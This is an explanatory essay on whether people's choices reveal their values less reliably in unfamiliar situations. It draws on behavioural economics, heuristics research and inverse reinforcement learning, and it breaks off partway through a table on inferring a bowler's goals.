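# Do people reveal their values less reliably in unfamiliar situations?

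## When a choice is evidence of a value

Economists, psychologists and policymakers learn much of what they know about people's values by watching what people choose. Someone who buys the more expensive coffee every morning probably likes it better. The inference is weaker when the person is new to the situation, because a newcomer may choose out of habit, misunderstand the situation, or lack a skill that comes with practice.

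People who have just opened a credit card account pay four times as much in fees as holders with at least four years' experience, according to data reviewed by Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) in *How are Preferences Revealed?*. The comparison controls for fixed differences between people, so the gap is not explained by careless customers who soon give up their cards. Each time a holder pays a late fee, the chance of paying one again the next month drops by a third. If new holders paid because they thought settling a bill late was worth the $30 or so, that chance would presumably not fall like this. Beshears and colleagues conclude that most new holders have not yet learned to manage the account.

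If people reveal their values less reliably in unfamiliar situations, an observer has to decide how far to discount the choices they make there. This matters to economists who judge policies by people's choices and to developers who train AI models on human ratings. Whether choices are less reliable there, and how large the discount should be, depends a good deal on what "reveal", "values" and "unfamiliar" mean.

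### Revealed preference, values and competence

A revealed preference is the ranking of options that would explain a person's observed choices. In the simplest case, a person picks x and not y from the pair {x, y}, so x is "strictly revealed preferred" to y, which economists write as xPy. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) explains that this interpretation requires only that the choices satisfy a consistency condition called the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which says roughly that someone who picks x when y is available must not pick y on another occasion when x is available. The definition does not refer to what the person knows or wants.

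A person's values are the preferences they would act on if they understood their options and could pick the best one. Economists call these normative preferences. Beshears and colleagues are willing to infer them from a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but not from a worker's decision to put all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified mutual fund, so she may have misunderstood the risk.

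Competence, or how well a person can turn their values into choices in a given situation, links the two ideas. *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2014) measures financial competence by how closely consumers' choices match those they would make if they properly understood their opportunities. Competence in this sense depends on the situation as well as the person, so a skilled surgeon may have very little of it when choosing a pension.

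Consistent choices need not be a sign of competence. Bernheim cites a proof that someone who chooses by going down a checklist will satisfy the Weak Axiom, so their choices will look exactly like those of someone maximizing a value. A newcomer using a borrowed checklist could therefore appear to have firm tastes. One pattern of choices can also fit several sets of values. In another of Bernheim's examples, a person splits a prize evenly with a partner only to avoid guilt, and would be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split. Letting the person choose who decides does not reveal this, because handing over the decision would cause the same guilt.

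### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

Sometimes a choice is unfamiliar because its outcomes are new. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe an expectant father shopping for his first baby stroller. He sees that some strollers are heavier than others, but he cannot tell whether a heavy one will be pleasantly stable or a nuisance to steer. A mother who has owned a heavy stroller knows that she wants a light one and looks only at those. The father can read the labels as well as she can, but he doesn't know what living with each stroller would be like, so he doesn't know how much weight should matter to him.

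In other cases, people are familiar with the outcomes but not with the task. People know what clean and dirty air are like, but few have ever had to put a price on the difference. Economists ask for such prices in contingent valuation surveys, in which people imagine a market for an environmental improvement and state what they would pay. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment in which people chose between better air quality and a better computer, and also gave a cash value for each. Of these people, 41% chose the better air quality but gave the computer a higher cash value.

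A person may also know both the outcomes and the task but follow a habit that no longer fits the environment. An American who looks left before stepping off a curb in Cardiff is doing what has worked since childhood, but the nearest traffic there comes from the right. ASIRT (2023), a road-safety organization, links many pedestrian deaths in Wales to visitors from countries that drive on the right, who do not expect traffic from that direction. Stepping into the road is a definite action, but it doesn't show how much the visitor values staying alive.

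These can occur together. A new employee who must pick a retirement plan has never been old, has never divided savings among funds, and has no feel for how markets behave.

### Where a choice can go wrong

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) break a decision into parts as groundwork for their experiments on risky choice. A person first has to characterize the problem, which means working out what the options are and what each would lead to. Someone who gets either wrong has misread the situation. The pedestrian in Cardiff knows the options (wait or step out) but is wrong about their consequences. The worker who thinks her employer's stock is the safe choice makes the same kind of mistake.

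The person must also judge which consequences are better. A failure of judgment means applying a standard other than the person's own objectives. The definition is clear, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a case of it. A critic might claim that people drink too much soda because they give health too little weight. The critic might show that the drinkers never thought about their health, hold false beliefs about the risks, or misunderstand what illness would do to their lives. Each of these is a misreading of consequences, so it is a failure of characterization rather than judgment. If a drinker understands all of this and still thinks the soda is worth having, further facts will not show that she is wrong.

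This seems right as a limit on outside critics, but less obviously right when people disown their own behavior. Beshears and colleagues quote figures in which 70% of American smokers say they want to quit. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought people often recognize some of their choices, such as those made calmly and with time to reflect, as closer to their "true self". Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, prints the correspondence in which he and Kahneman argued about this, and finds the idea of a true self problematic. We can avoid part of this dispute if we define values by what a person would choose with full understanding and the ability to pick the best option. This definition corrects for misunderstanding and for failure to find the best option, while leaving the standard to the person.

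A person who has the facts and the standard can still err through poor search, failing to find or pick the best option. This is a failure of optimization. American savers at the end of 2005 had 8,454 mutual funds to choose from, too many to compare without a shortcut, such as looking only at one company's funds. A saver may understand every fund she looks at and still miss the one that suits her best. Such failures are hard to detect because she would answer every question about her options correctly. Bernheim and colleagues describe a person who dislikes risk but finds it tiring to apply that dislike to small sums, and so picks the higher average payoff. An observer would record this person as indifferent to risk.

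A flawed decision process can still lead to the right option by luck. A shortcut can also be sensible given the effort it saves, which is why Bernheim and colleagues refer to "improvable" choices rather than mistakes. But sensible shortcuts make it just as hard to infer people's values from their behavior as foolish ones do.

### How much one choice tells an observer

A common way to model imperfect choice, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden, treats it as a noisy reading of value. Let d be the value of option A to the person minus the value of option B. The probability that the person picks A is then

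P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·d))

where β is choice precision, a number for how strongly choices follow value differences. At β = 0 the person picks at random, whatever the options are worth. As β grows, the person picks the more valuable option almost every time.

Suppose a diner values either dish A or dish B more than the other by 1, and an observer thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The diner orders A. If β = 3, a diner orders the dish she values more 95% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the observer should be 95% sure that she values A more. If β = 0.5, she orders the dish she values more only 62% of the time, so the observer should be only 62% sure. An observer who assumes β = 3 for a newcomer whose β is 0.5 will be 95% sure after a single order, but will be wrong 38% of the time.

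More observations help, but slowly. Each order of A multiplies the odds in favor of "values A more" by exp(β), which is about 1.65 when β = 0.5, and each order of B divides them by the same amount. Reaching 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes six more orders of A than of B. A diner who values A more picks A 62% of the time and B 38%, so A's lead grows by about a quarter of an order per visit, and the observer needs about 25 visits on average. The visits must also be independent, so orders repeated out of habit count as only one choice.

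Two limits of the formula matter for newcomers. First, only the product of β and d affects behavior, so someone who barely cares will produce the same data as someone who cares a great deal but cannot tell the options apart. Second, the formula assumes that errors don't consistently favor one option. Suppose a misleading menu makes dish A look better than it is by 2. A diner who values B more by 1 will then order exactly like a diner who isn't misled and values A more by 1. After about 25 visits, the observer will typically be 95% sure of the wrong answer. This is systematic error, which repeatedly pushes choices in one direction, and collecting more choices makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

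### Conditions that separate choices from values

Beshears and colleagues name five conditions in which they expect revealed preferences to differ from values: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs between the present and the future. Most of their evidence comes from retirement saving in the United States.

Passive choice means going along with a default. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up themselves. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the range was 86% to 96%. It is hard to believe that the employees' values differed that much, so at least one of these rates must be a poor guide to what they wanted. Complexity leads people to put off deciding and to favor simple options, and it makes their choices noisier. Participation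 is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on a plan's menu.

Limited personal experience is the factor most relevant to unfamiliar situations. People learn from feedback on their own actions, as the card holders did from late fees, but a middle-aged worker gets almost no feedback on whether she is saving enough. Watching other people seems to be a weak substitute. After the bankruptcies of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing wiped out retirement accounts full of company stock, workers at other firms barely reduced their holdings of their own employers' stock.

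Marketing can lead people to pay more for little or no benefit. Funds that all track the S&P 500 charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and differences in service do not account for the range. A person's choices can also conflict over time. Suppose someone gives future costs and benefits half the weight of present ones, and considers an investment that costs 4 and returns 6 one period later. Well in advance, the investment is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to her, so she plans to make it. When the time comes, the cost counts in full, the investment is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and she backs out. Her plan and her final choice reveal opposite preferences, and her choices alone do not show which one reflects her values.

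Beshears and colleagues think choices can still be evidence of values. They describe six methods for identifying values, consider none ideal, and recommend using them together. In structural estimation, a researcher fits a model of behavior that includes people's errors, then separates their values from those errors. This takes a lot of work and can fail if the model is wrong. Another method is to remove the default and require an active decision. One firm required new employees to decide about the savings plan within 30 days. About 95% did so, and enrollment was between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly nearer the opt-out rate. Researchers can also aggregate many people's choices so that random errors cancel, but this works only if the errors do not lean in one direction, as they probably do with employer stock. Finally, researchers can ask people what they want. At one company, two-thirds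 of survey respondents said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months. Almost none did, but their statements are still some evidence of their goals.

The other two methods rely on experience. Asymptotic choice gives more weight to what people do after long practice, so a card holder's choices in the fifth year count for more than those in the first month. This method depends on the environment staying reasonably stable over that time. Informed preferences give more weight to experts without conflicts of interest and to people with substantial training in the matter. A little instruction does not seem to be enough to qualify. A two-page survey that taught workers about their employer's matching contribution did not get them to enroll, even when they were passing up free money.

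### Discovered and constructed preferences

All six methods are meant to find a person's preferences, but researchers disagree about whether a newcomer has any to find. One view is that preferences are discovered, meaning that people already have stable tastes and learn about them through experience. The economist Charles Plott set out this position in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden summarizes it, biases can sway people at unfamiliar tasks, but with enough practice and incentive they make considered choices that reflect what they preferred all along.

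A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever cues the question makes prominent. Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. He borrows an old joke in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says "They ain't nothing till I call them," much as a constructed preference doesn't exist until the person is asked.

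The standard evidence for construction is the preference reversal, in which two equivalent ways of asking yield opposite rankings. Slovic recounts an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. The P bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The $ bet offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% reversed their ranking by pricing the $ bet higher.

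A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic suggests that this was not mere noise for at least one student. On all three occasions he chose the safer of two bets, yet he bid 400 points for it each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. Since 400 was the most the safer bet could pay, he seems to have taken his price straight from the prize. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021) makes the general point that random slips would produce some reversals, but do not explain why people choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher much more often than they do the opposite. The usual explanation is that asking people for a price makes them think about the money. When these researchers tracked the eyes of 59 students, those who set prices looked more at the amounts, relative to the odds, than those who ranked the bets without naming a price.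 Where a student looked was only modestly related to how far that student overpriced a bet.

Slovic warns against assuming that the choices are right and the prices wrong, because "overpricing" means only that a price is high compared with a choice, and the choice may reflect cues of its own.

Plott himself had tried to eliminate reversals in 1979, when he and David Grether reran the experiment with controls for thirteen possible objections, including weak incentives and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried the milder treatment of letting people watch the bets play out before deciding. Standard reversals became less frequent, but the lopsided pattern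 remained. Someone who thinks preferences are discovered can say that the markets brought out a taste people already had. The obvious reply is that penalties for inconsistency teach people to be consistent, whichever answer they settle on.

In the letters that Sugden prints, Kahneman allows that people can sometimes tell which of their conflicting answers reflects what they want, and sometimes cannot. He had informally asked people whether they would buy a theater ticket after losing one they had already paid for, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who heard the lost-ticket question first often said no, then switched to yes for the lost cash. People who heard the questions in the other order said yes both times. Kahneman took this to mean that they regarded the cash version as the better guide to what they wanted. But when he showed people that their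 answers about a public health program changed when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost, they were dumbfounded and could not say which answer was theirs.

If preferences are discovered, a person's first choice is weak evidence of a real preference, and their hundredth is good evidence. In the formula, β rises and systematic errors shrink with practice, while d stays the same. Choices and prices should come to agree, and people with the same tastes should end up making the same choices, whatever default or wording they started with. If preferences are constructed, d itself depends on the question. A first choice then mostly reflects which cues stood out, and even the hundredth may change when the question is asked in a new way.

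Even so, a person's hundredth choice in a category may well be steadier than their first. Hoeffler and Ariely argue that people construct their preferences when they first encounter a category, and that these preferences stabilize with experience. Steadiness is therefore a poor test of whether a choice reflects a value, because steady choices can come from a lasting taste or from growing used to an early answer. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to give people different cues at the start and see whether their later choices converge.

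## Rules of thumb fitted to familiar environments

In a new situation, people usually rely on rules that have worked elsewhere. An American pedestrian in Cardiff, for example, may look left first out of habit, although the nearest traffic comes from the right. Such a rule is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information. Whether it serves the person's values depends on the surroundings, so an observer has to know both the rule and the surroundings.

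### Mind and environment

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Someone who studies only one blade will not find out how the scissors cut. In *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, Gigerenzer and Todd retell his example of animals that need only food. An animal can find randomly scattered heaps of food by running around aimlessly, without learning anything. If the food is hidden in patches that certain cues reveal, the animal does better if it can learn and remember those cues.

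Gigerenzer and Todd call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of an environment, so the same heuristic can be good in one environment and bad in another. Economists instead ask for consistency, and their Weak Axiom applies to choices in any environment.

Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, divide the research into two jobs that match Simon's blades. Researchers have to identify the heuristics in people's "adaptive toolbox" and work out, by experiment, simulation and mathematics, where each one succeeds and fails. Organ donation shows why they want both. In the US, 28% of people are potential donors, compared with 99.9% in France. Todd and Gigerenzer attribute the gap to a heuristic that most people in both countries seem to share, which is to stick with the default if there is one. Most US states count people as non-donors until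 they sign up, while France counts them as donors until they object. As with the savings plans that enrolled workers automatically, the percentages reveal little about how much anyone values donation.

### Take-the-best and the lexicographic rule

The best-known tool in the box is take-the-best, a model of how people judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The person knows some yes-or-no facts about each city, called cues. As Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe it in *Homo Heuristicus*, she then takes three steps:

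1. She goes through the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. She stops at the first cue that favors one city over the other.
3. She names the city that this cue favors and ignores all remaining cues.

The validity of a cue is the proportion of the inferences it allows that are correct. Suppose someone is judging which of two cities is larger, and the cue is whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. If exactly one city has a team in 50 of the pairs she knows, and that city is the larger one in 45 of them, the validity is 45/50 = 0.9. If this is her most valid cue, she checks it first when she meets a new pair. If only one city has a team, she names that city without checking whether the other has an airport, a university or a cathedral. If both cities have teams, or neither does, she moves on to the next cue.

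Someone can instead give each cue a weight, add up the weights in each city's favor, and name the city with the higher total. Three minor cues can then outweigh a major one, which never happens under take-the-best.

The lexicographic rule applies the same procedure to preferences. A person compares the options on the attribute she cares about most, picks the best one, and considers the next attribute only if there is a tie. The name comes from dictionaries, which put "azure" before "baby" because of the first letter alone. The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa thought that relying on such rules would "rarely pass a test of reasonableness". Gigerenzer and Brighton object that Keeney and Raiffa never tested this intuition.

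Gigerenzer's group mostly tested take-the-best, and its success in those tests does not automatically carry over to preferences. Researchers can check a judgment about a city's population against the actual figure. The right choice of flat depends only on what the tenant wants, so a researcher must already know her values to score a lexicographic choice. One way to connect the two is to treat the choice as a forecast. A renter who chooses by commute is using it as a cue to guess which flat she will be happier in. The cue's validity is the share of cases in which the flat closer to work is also the one she would be happier in.

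### When ignoring information helps

Gigerenzer's group compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates the best weight for every cue. They used 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to pick which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to one part of the data and tested it on the rest. Regression fitted the first part better, but on average it predicted the rest less well. It also used 7.7 cues per judgment, against 2.4 for take-the-best. Experienced decision theorists whom the group asked to guess the result consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

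Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by splitting a method's prediction error into parts:

Total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

If a method learns from many samples of the same size, its bias is the distance between its average answer and the truth, and its variance is how much its answers vary from sample to sample. Noise is the part that no method can predict. Leaving noise aside, a method's error is its bias squared plus its variance. Suppose a simple rule always misses by 2 in the same direction, whatever the data, so its error is 2² = 4. A careful method has no bias, but it estimates its weights from n past cases, which gives it a variance of 80/n. Its error is 8 with 10 cases, 4 with 20 and 2 with 40, so the simple rule is more accurate when there are fewer than 20 cases.

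Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same trade-off with temperatures. They invented a place where temperature follows a cubic curve over the year, and drew samples of 30 noisy readings. Quadratic curves fitted to these samples predicted the temperature better on average than tenth-degree curves did, even though a quadratic curve cannot match a cubic one. Tenth-degree curves can match it, but they also fit the noise in the readings.

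This is encouraging for newcomers, up to a point. Someone who has just arrived in a city has seen few flats, and careful weighing does worst when experience is limited. But the tests on the 20 data sets used new cases from the same environment each method had been fitted to. The high schools in the test were new, for example, but the link between dropout rates and the cues was the same as before. For a newcomer, that link may have changed. Gigerenzer and Todd argue that simplicity also makes heuristics robust to environmental change. They may be right, but these tests cannot show it because the pattern stayed the same.

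### A renter in a new city

Suppose a renter gives a short commute a weight of 4, good light 3 and quiet 3. In her home town the three go together. The offices are beside a park, and the flats near them are bright and quiet, while those farther out are dark and face the main road, so she has learned to choose the flat with the shortest commute. Then she moves to a city where the offices are in a crowded center.

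| Flat | Short commute (4) | Light (3) | Quiet (3) | Value to the renter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home town, near work | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| Home town, farther out | no | no | no | 0 |
| New city, flat X | yes | no | no | 4 |
| New city, flat Y | no | yes | yes | 6 |

In her home town, the rule leads her to the same choice she would make by adding up all three values. In the new city, she follows the rule and takes X, although Y is worth more to her.

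An observer who assumes that she weighed everything will conclude that the commute matters more to her than light and quiet combined. In fact, the commute has a weight of 4, and light and quiet have a combined weight of 6. Watching her for longer will not correct the error, because she will go by the commute at the next viewing as well.

Her choices at home don't help much either. Anyone who gives all three attributes some positive weight would take the flat near work, so those choices reveal nothing about how she trades one attribute against another. To learn that, the observer needs to see her choose when a short commute conflicts with light and quiet. She faces such choices only in the new city, where she still uses a rule she formed without ever having to make that trade, so even these choices are unreliable evidence of her values.

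An observer who knew her home town could interpret her choice of X more carefully. Where short commutes, light and quiet always come together, a habit of taking the shortest commute might come from liking any of them, so her choice is weak evidence about how much she likes each one.

### Rules that outlast the conditions they suited

Experimenters have produced behavior similar to the imaginary renter's in the laboratory. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described the Einstellung effect, in which people who have practiced one method keep using it when a better one is available. *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) reran his experiment with 81 students and varied the amount of practice.

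The students had to work out how to measure a target amount of water with three unmarked jars, A, B and C. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then fill C twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. All the practice problems required this long method, B − A − 2C. Two test problems then also allowed a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the long method works, but so does A − C, or 23 − 3. Only the shortcut could solve the next problem, and the two after that allowed either method.

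| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both early test problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the shortcut-only problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the shortcut on both late test problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Luchins had thought that practice beyond a single problem made no difference. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the individual percentages are shaky, but the overall decline is clear. The students were told to be fast as well as accurate, so they had no reason to want the long method. On most of the test problems, using it only meant some extra arithmetic. But more than half of the students with 40 practice problems got the wrong answer on the problem that only the shortcut could solve.

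Many students switched to the shortcut after the long method failed. In the group with ten practice problems, the share using the shortcut on both test problems rose from none to 60%. Nothing similar prompts the renter to reconsider, because flat X never fails outright and she can't compare it with flat Y, where she hasn't lived.

Bröder and Schiffer (2006) studied what people do when the payoffs change without any such failure. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, describes their first experiment and reanalyzes the data. Participants chose among the shares of three companies 160 times. They could look up four cues about each company, but each one they looked up cost them 4% of the gain from that choice. Some participants started in an environment where weighing the cues paid best, and others started where take-the-best did. After 80 choices, the experimenters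 moved half of the participants to the opposite environment and gave half of those a hint that something had changed.

Rieskamp classified participants as weighers or users of take-the-best, depending on which strategy better predicted their choices. Among people who started in the environment where weighing worked best, 58% were weighers during their first 80 choices. Among those who moved there after 80 choices in the other environment, only 27% were. Both groups made 80 choices there, so the gap presumably comes from the earlier training. The carry-over was weaker in the other direction. Where take-the-best worked best, Rieskamp classified 79% of the people who started there as using it, and 65% of those who moved there later. In their own analysis, Bröder and Schiffer found no switch to take-the-best among the people who moved there later, but they also tested more versions of weighing,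 which gave people more ways to count as weighers.

Bröder and Schiffer thought that people reflect on which strategy will pay when a task is new, then settle into a routine and stop checking. Rieskamp thinks ordinary learning is enough to explain the results. In his model each strategy has an expectancy q, which starts from the person's initial leaning and grows with every payoff the strategy brings. The person picks take-the-best with probability

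P(take-the-best) = q(take-the-best) / [q(take-the-best) + q(weighing)]

Suppose that after 80 choices the expectancy is 90 for take-the-best and 10 for weighing. The person now tries weighing only once in ten choices, so she is slow to notice that it has become the better strategy. With the values Rieskamp estimated, weighing would have become the more likely strategy only about 100 choices after the experiment ended. The participants seem to have adapted faster than that, so the model overstates how long they would have kept favoring take-the-best.

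If people reflect at the start and think less later, their first choices in a plainly new situation deserve extra weight from an observer. If Rieskamp is right, those choices mostly reflect what worked somewhere else. His reanalysis favors the learning explanation. Even among people who spent the whole experiment where weighing worked best, take-the-best described the first 40 choices better, and weighing overtook it only gradually.

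In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed how a whole game looked but kept its underlying structure, whereas a share-picking task changes only in its payoffs. The player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key and take it to a door. A different group of 120 people played each version. The researchers did not explain the goal, but asked players to finish as quickly as they could and paid them $1 for finishing.

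The original game was new to these people too, but they knew what keys, doors and spikes are usually for, and they finished it in 1.8 minutes on average, dying 3.3 times. In another version, plain colored blocks replaced the objects and ladders, and players took 4.3 minutes and died 11.1 times. Nearly everyone in the original game reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when both were blocks. The other 78 couldn't tell which block was which, but an observer who inferred their goals from their routes would think they cared more about the door.

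Dubey and colleagues also made a version with misleading pictures. Coins and ice cream replaced the monster and the spikes, fire replaced the ladders, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. Players took 6.1 minutes on this version, significantly longer than on the one with blocks. In the choice formula, the blocks lower β because players have little to guide them. The ice cream is worse, because it repeatedly draws players toward what kills them. When the researchers hid nearly all the visual cues at once, the average time rose to 20 minutes, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

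Players' prior expectations helped far more than they hurt in the ordinary game. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones. A learning program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million for either version. People coped well with a new game as long as familiar signs kept their usual meaning, so newness alone did not cause their difficulty.

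In all three experiments the researchers set the goal, so they could distinguish a method that participants kept using from a real preference. This is harder when participants choose their own goals. For example, economists still disagree about whether generosity toward strangers in laboratory games reflects a value or a habit of cooperating carried over from daily life.

### From "heuristic" to "poor evidence"

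Choices made by rule of thumb are poor evidence of a person's values only if the rule leads to a different choice than those values would, and the observer does not allow for the rule. In the home town, the two lead to the same choice, so the renter's choices are as good a guide to which flat she prefers as those of someone who weighs everything.

Defenders of heuristics add that careful weighing isn't a safe alternative for a newcomer. After three viewings, she may conclude that the street outside Y is always noisy when a truck just happened to be unloading. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* makes the stronger claim that, in many circumstances, rationality requires people to use fast and frugal heuristics. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a case in which ignorance helped. Tennis novices who recognize only one of two players usually predict that the one they know will win. Predictions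 based on how many novices recognized each player were right for 72% of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for predictions based on experts' ratings. People also seem to notice when this heuristic doesn't apply. Few use name recognition to judge the size of Chernobyl, because they know they have heard of it for reasons other than its size.

This is a good defense of the people who choose, but it helps the observer less, because a rule can improve people's decisions while making those decisions less useful as data. In the earlier example, the simple rule had an error of 4, all of it bias, and the careful method had an error of 8 after ten cases, all of it variance. Someone making a single decision does better with the rule. But an observer who averages over 25 careful people, each with different past cases, cuts the variance to 8/25, or about 0.3. Averaging over 25 people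 who all use the same rule leaves the error at 4, because they share the same bias.

Critics complain that researchers often decide whether a rule fits its environment only after seeing how well it worked, which lets them explain any success as a good fit and any failure as a bad one. The program's history partly supports this complaint. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that their group expected take-the-best to lose slightly to regression in its first contest, and only later worked out why it won. In another test, most portfolios of stocks that ordinary people recognized beat the market, but Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, points out that this was one trial in a rising market and may have been luck.

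Gigerenzer and Brighton report a simulation that is more damaging, because in this case the theory did make a prediction. Mathematical results had shown that take-the-best has no bias when the cues are unrelated to one another and lesser cues can never outweigh a better one, which suggested it would do well in such environments. Yet it did worse there than a more laborious version of the same rule, which reorders the cues to allow for connections between them. The laborious version had lower variance, and the prediction was based only on bias.

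Still, researchers can sometimes predict which strategy will suit an environment. Todd and Gigerenzer expect take-the-best to do well where some cues are much more valid than others and the cues overlap, and counting cues to do well where they are about equally valid and overlap little. Bröder and Schiffer could build their two environments because they knew beforehand which strategy each would reward. The larger gap is that nobody has explained how people recognize which environment they are in, which Todd and Gigerenzer call an open question. Regular patterns and quick feedback help, and they also allow expertise to form, but a newcomer has had little feedback.

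An observer may be able to check whether a rule of thumb fits a new environment before seeing how the choice turns out. In the renter's case, the observer only needs to compare listings in both places to see whether short commutes still come with light and quiet. If they do, her choice is about as good evidence of her values as it was at home; otherwise, it mainly reflects where she used to live.

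### When the rule is the value

The renter's rule was a shortcut to other things she wanted. Another person who chooses by commute alone might mean it.

The strictest case is a lexicographic preference, in which no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. Standard theories of rational choice rule this out with the Archimedean axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that without the axiom, a person can prefer one option infinitely more than another. Suppose a mother ranks a safe child and an extra dollar first, a safe child without the dollar second, and a hurt child last. The axiom implies that she would find some gamble between the best and worst outcomes exactly as good as the middle one. If she would refuse every such gamble, however small the risk, no finite weights can describe her preferences.

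Few people live like this. Parents who would say they reject the gamble still drive their children across town for ice cream. A renter with a lexicographic preference for a short commute would put up with any amount of darkness and noise to save one minute of travel. Most people who say they choose by commute would give up that minute for a much better flat, which suggests that their rule roughly summarizes the weights they give to the commute and other features.

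Gigerenzer and Todd describe a more common reason for choosing on a single ground, that people cannot always measure their reasons on a common scale. Charles Darwin once listed the pros and cons of marrying, with children and companionship on one side and the conversation of clever men on the other. To weigh these, he would have had to decide how many conversations equal one child. Gigerenzer and Todd suggest that he may instead have decided on one point, the wish for a constant companion. If he had no common scale for his reasons, they had no true weights for his rule to misrepresent or for an observer to estimate. His choice still shows that companionship mattered to him, but, as with constructed preferences, it doesn't show that companionship would have prevailed if another reason had been uppermost in his mind that day.

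A rule can also be a commitment. A vegetarian in a foreign restaurant refuses every dish with meat in it, including dishes she has never seen. Like the renter, she applies a simple rule from home in a new place and ignores everything else about her options. But she wants the rule to apply everywhere, and would think less of herself if she dropped it because the local stew was especially good.

The two women differ in how they respond to learning what their rule makes them give up. If someone points out that Y is bright and quiet, and the renter sees what that would be like day to day, she will change her mind. The vegetarian will not, because she already accepts that she is missing a good stew. A person's values are what she would choose by if she understood her options, so this response is better evidence of them than her original choice. But the evidence is not always available at the time.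 The renter may have to spend a winter in flat X before she understands what she gave up.

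## Inferring goals from people whose skill is unknown

An observer who knew the renter's home town could allow for her rule, but a computer program that learns what people want by watching them usually lacks this background knowledge. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer an agent's goal from its observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and the program searches for behavior that earns a high reward. In IRL, the program observes the behavior and infers the reward.

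Programmers want to infer goals from behavior because many goals are hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route quality improved by 16 to 24%. Economists have worked on the same problem since at least the 1980s. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), for example, used Danish car owners' behavior under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars to estimate what the owners want, then predicted what they would do under lower taxes. Denmark had hardly ever changed the tax, so there was little past behavior to copy, but people's goals should still apply when the tax changes.

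Commuters and car owners have had plenty of practice, but a program that observes beginners has to separate their goals from their lack of skill in pursuing them.

### One behavior, many goals

A beginner at a bowling alley keeps rolling the ball into the gutter. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that her behavior alone cannot establish that she wants to hit the pins and can't, though everyone watching assumes it.

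They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's biases and lack of skill. Behavior, written π, is what the planner produces from the reward:

p(R) = π

The observer sees π and wants to know R. Armstrong and Mindermann even let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further watching cannot help. Many pairs still fit:

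| What the bowler wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To hit the pins | She tries to, but lacks skill |
| To miss the pins | She reverses her own goal, then pursues the reversed goal just as clumsily |
| Nothing at all | She rolls this way whatever she wants |
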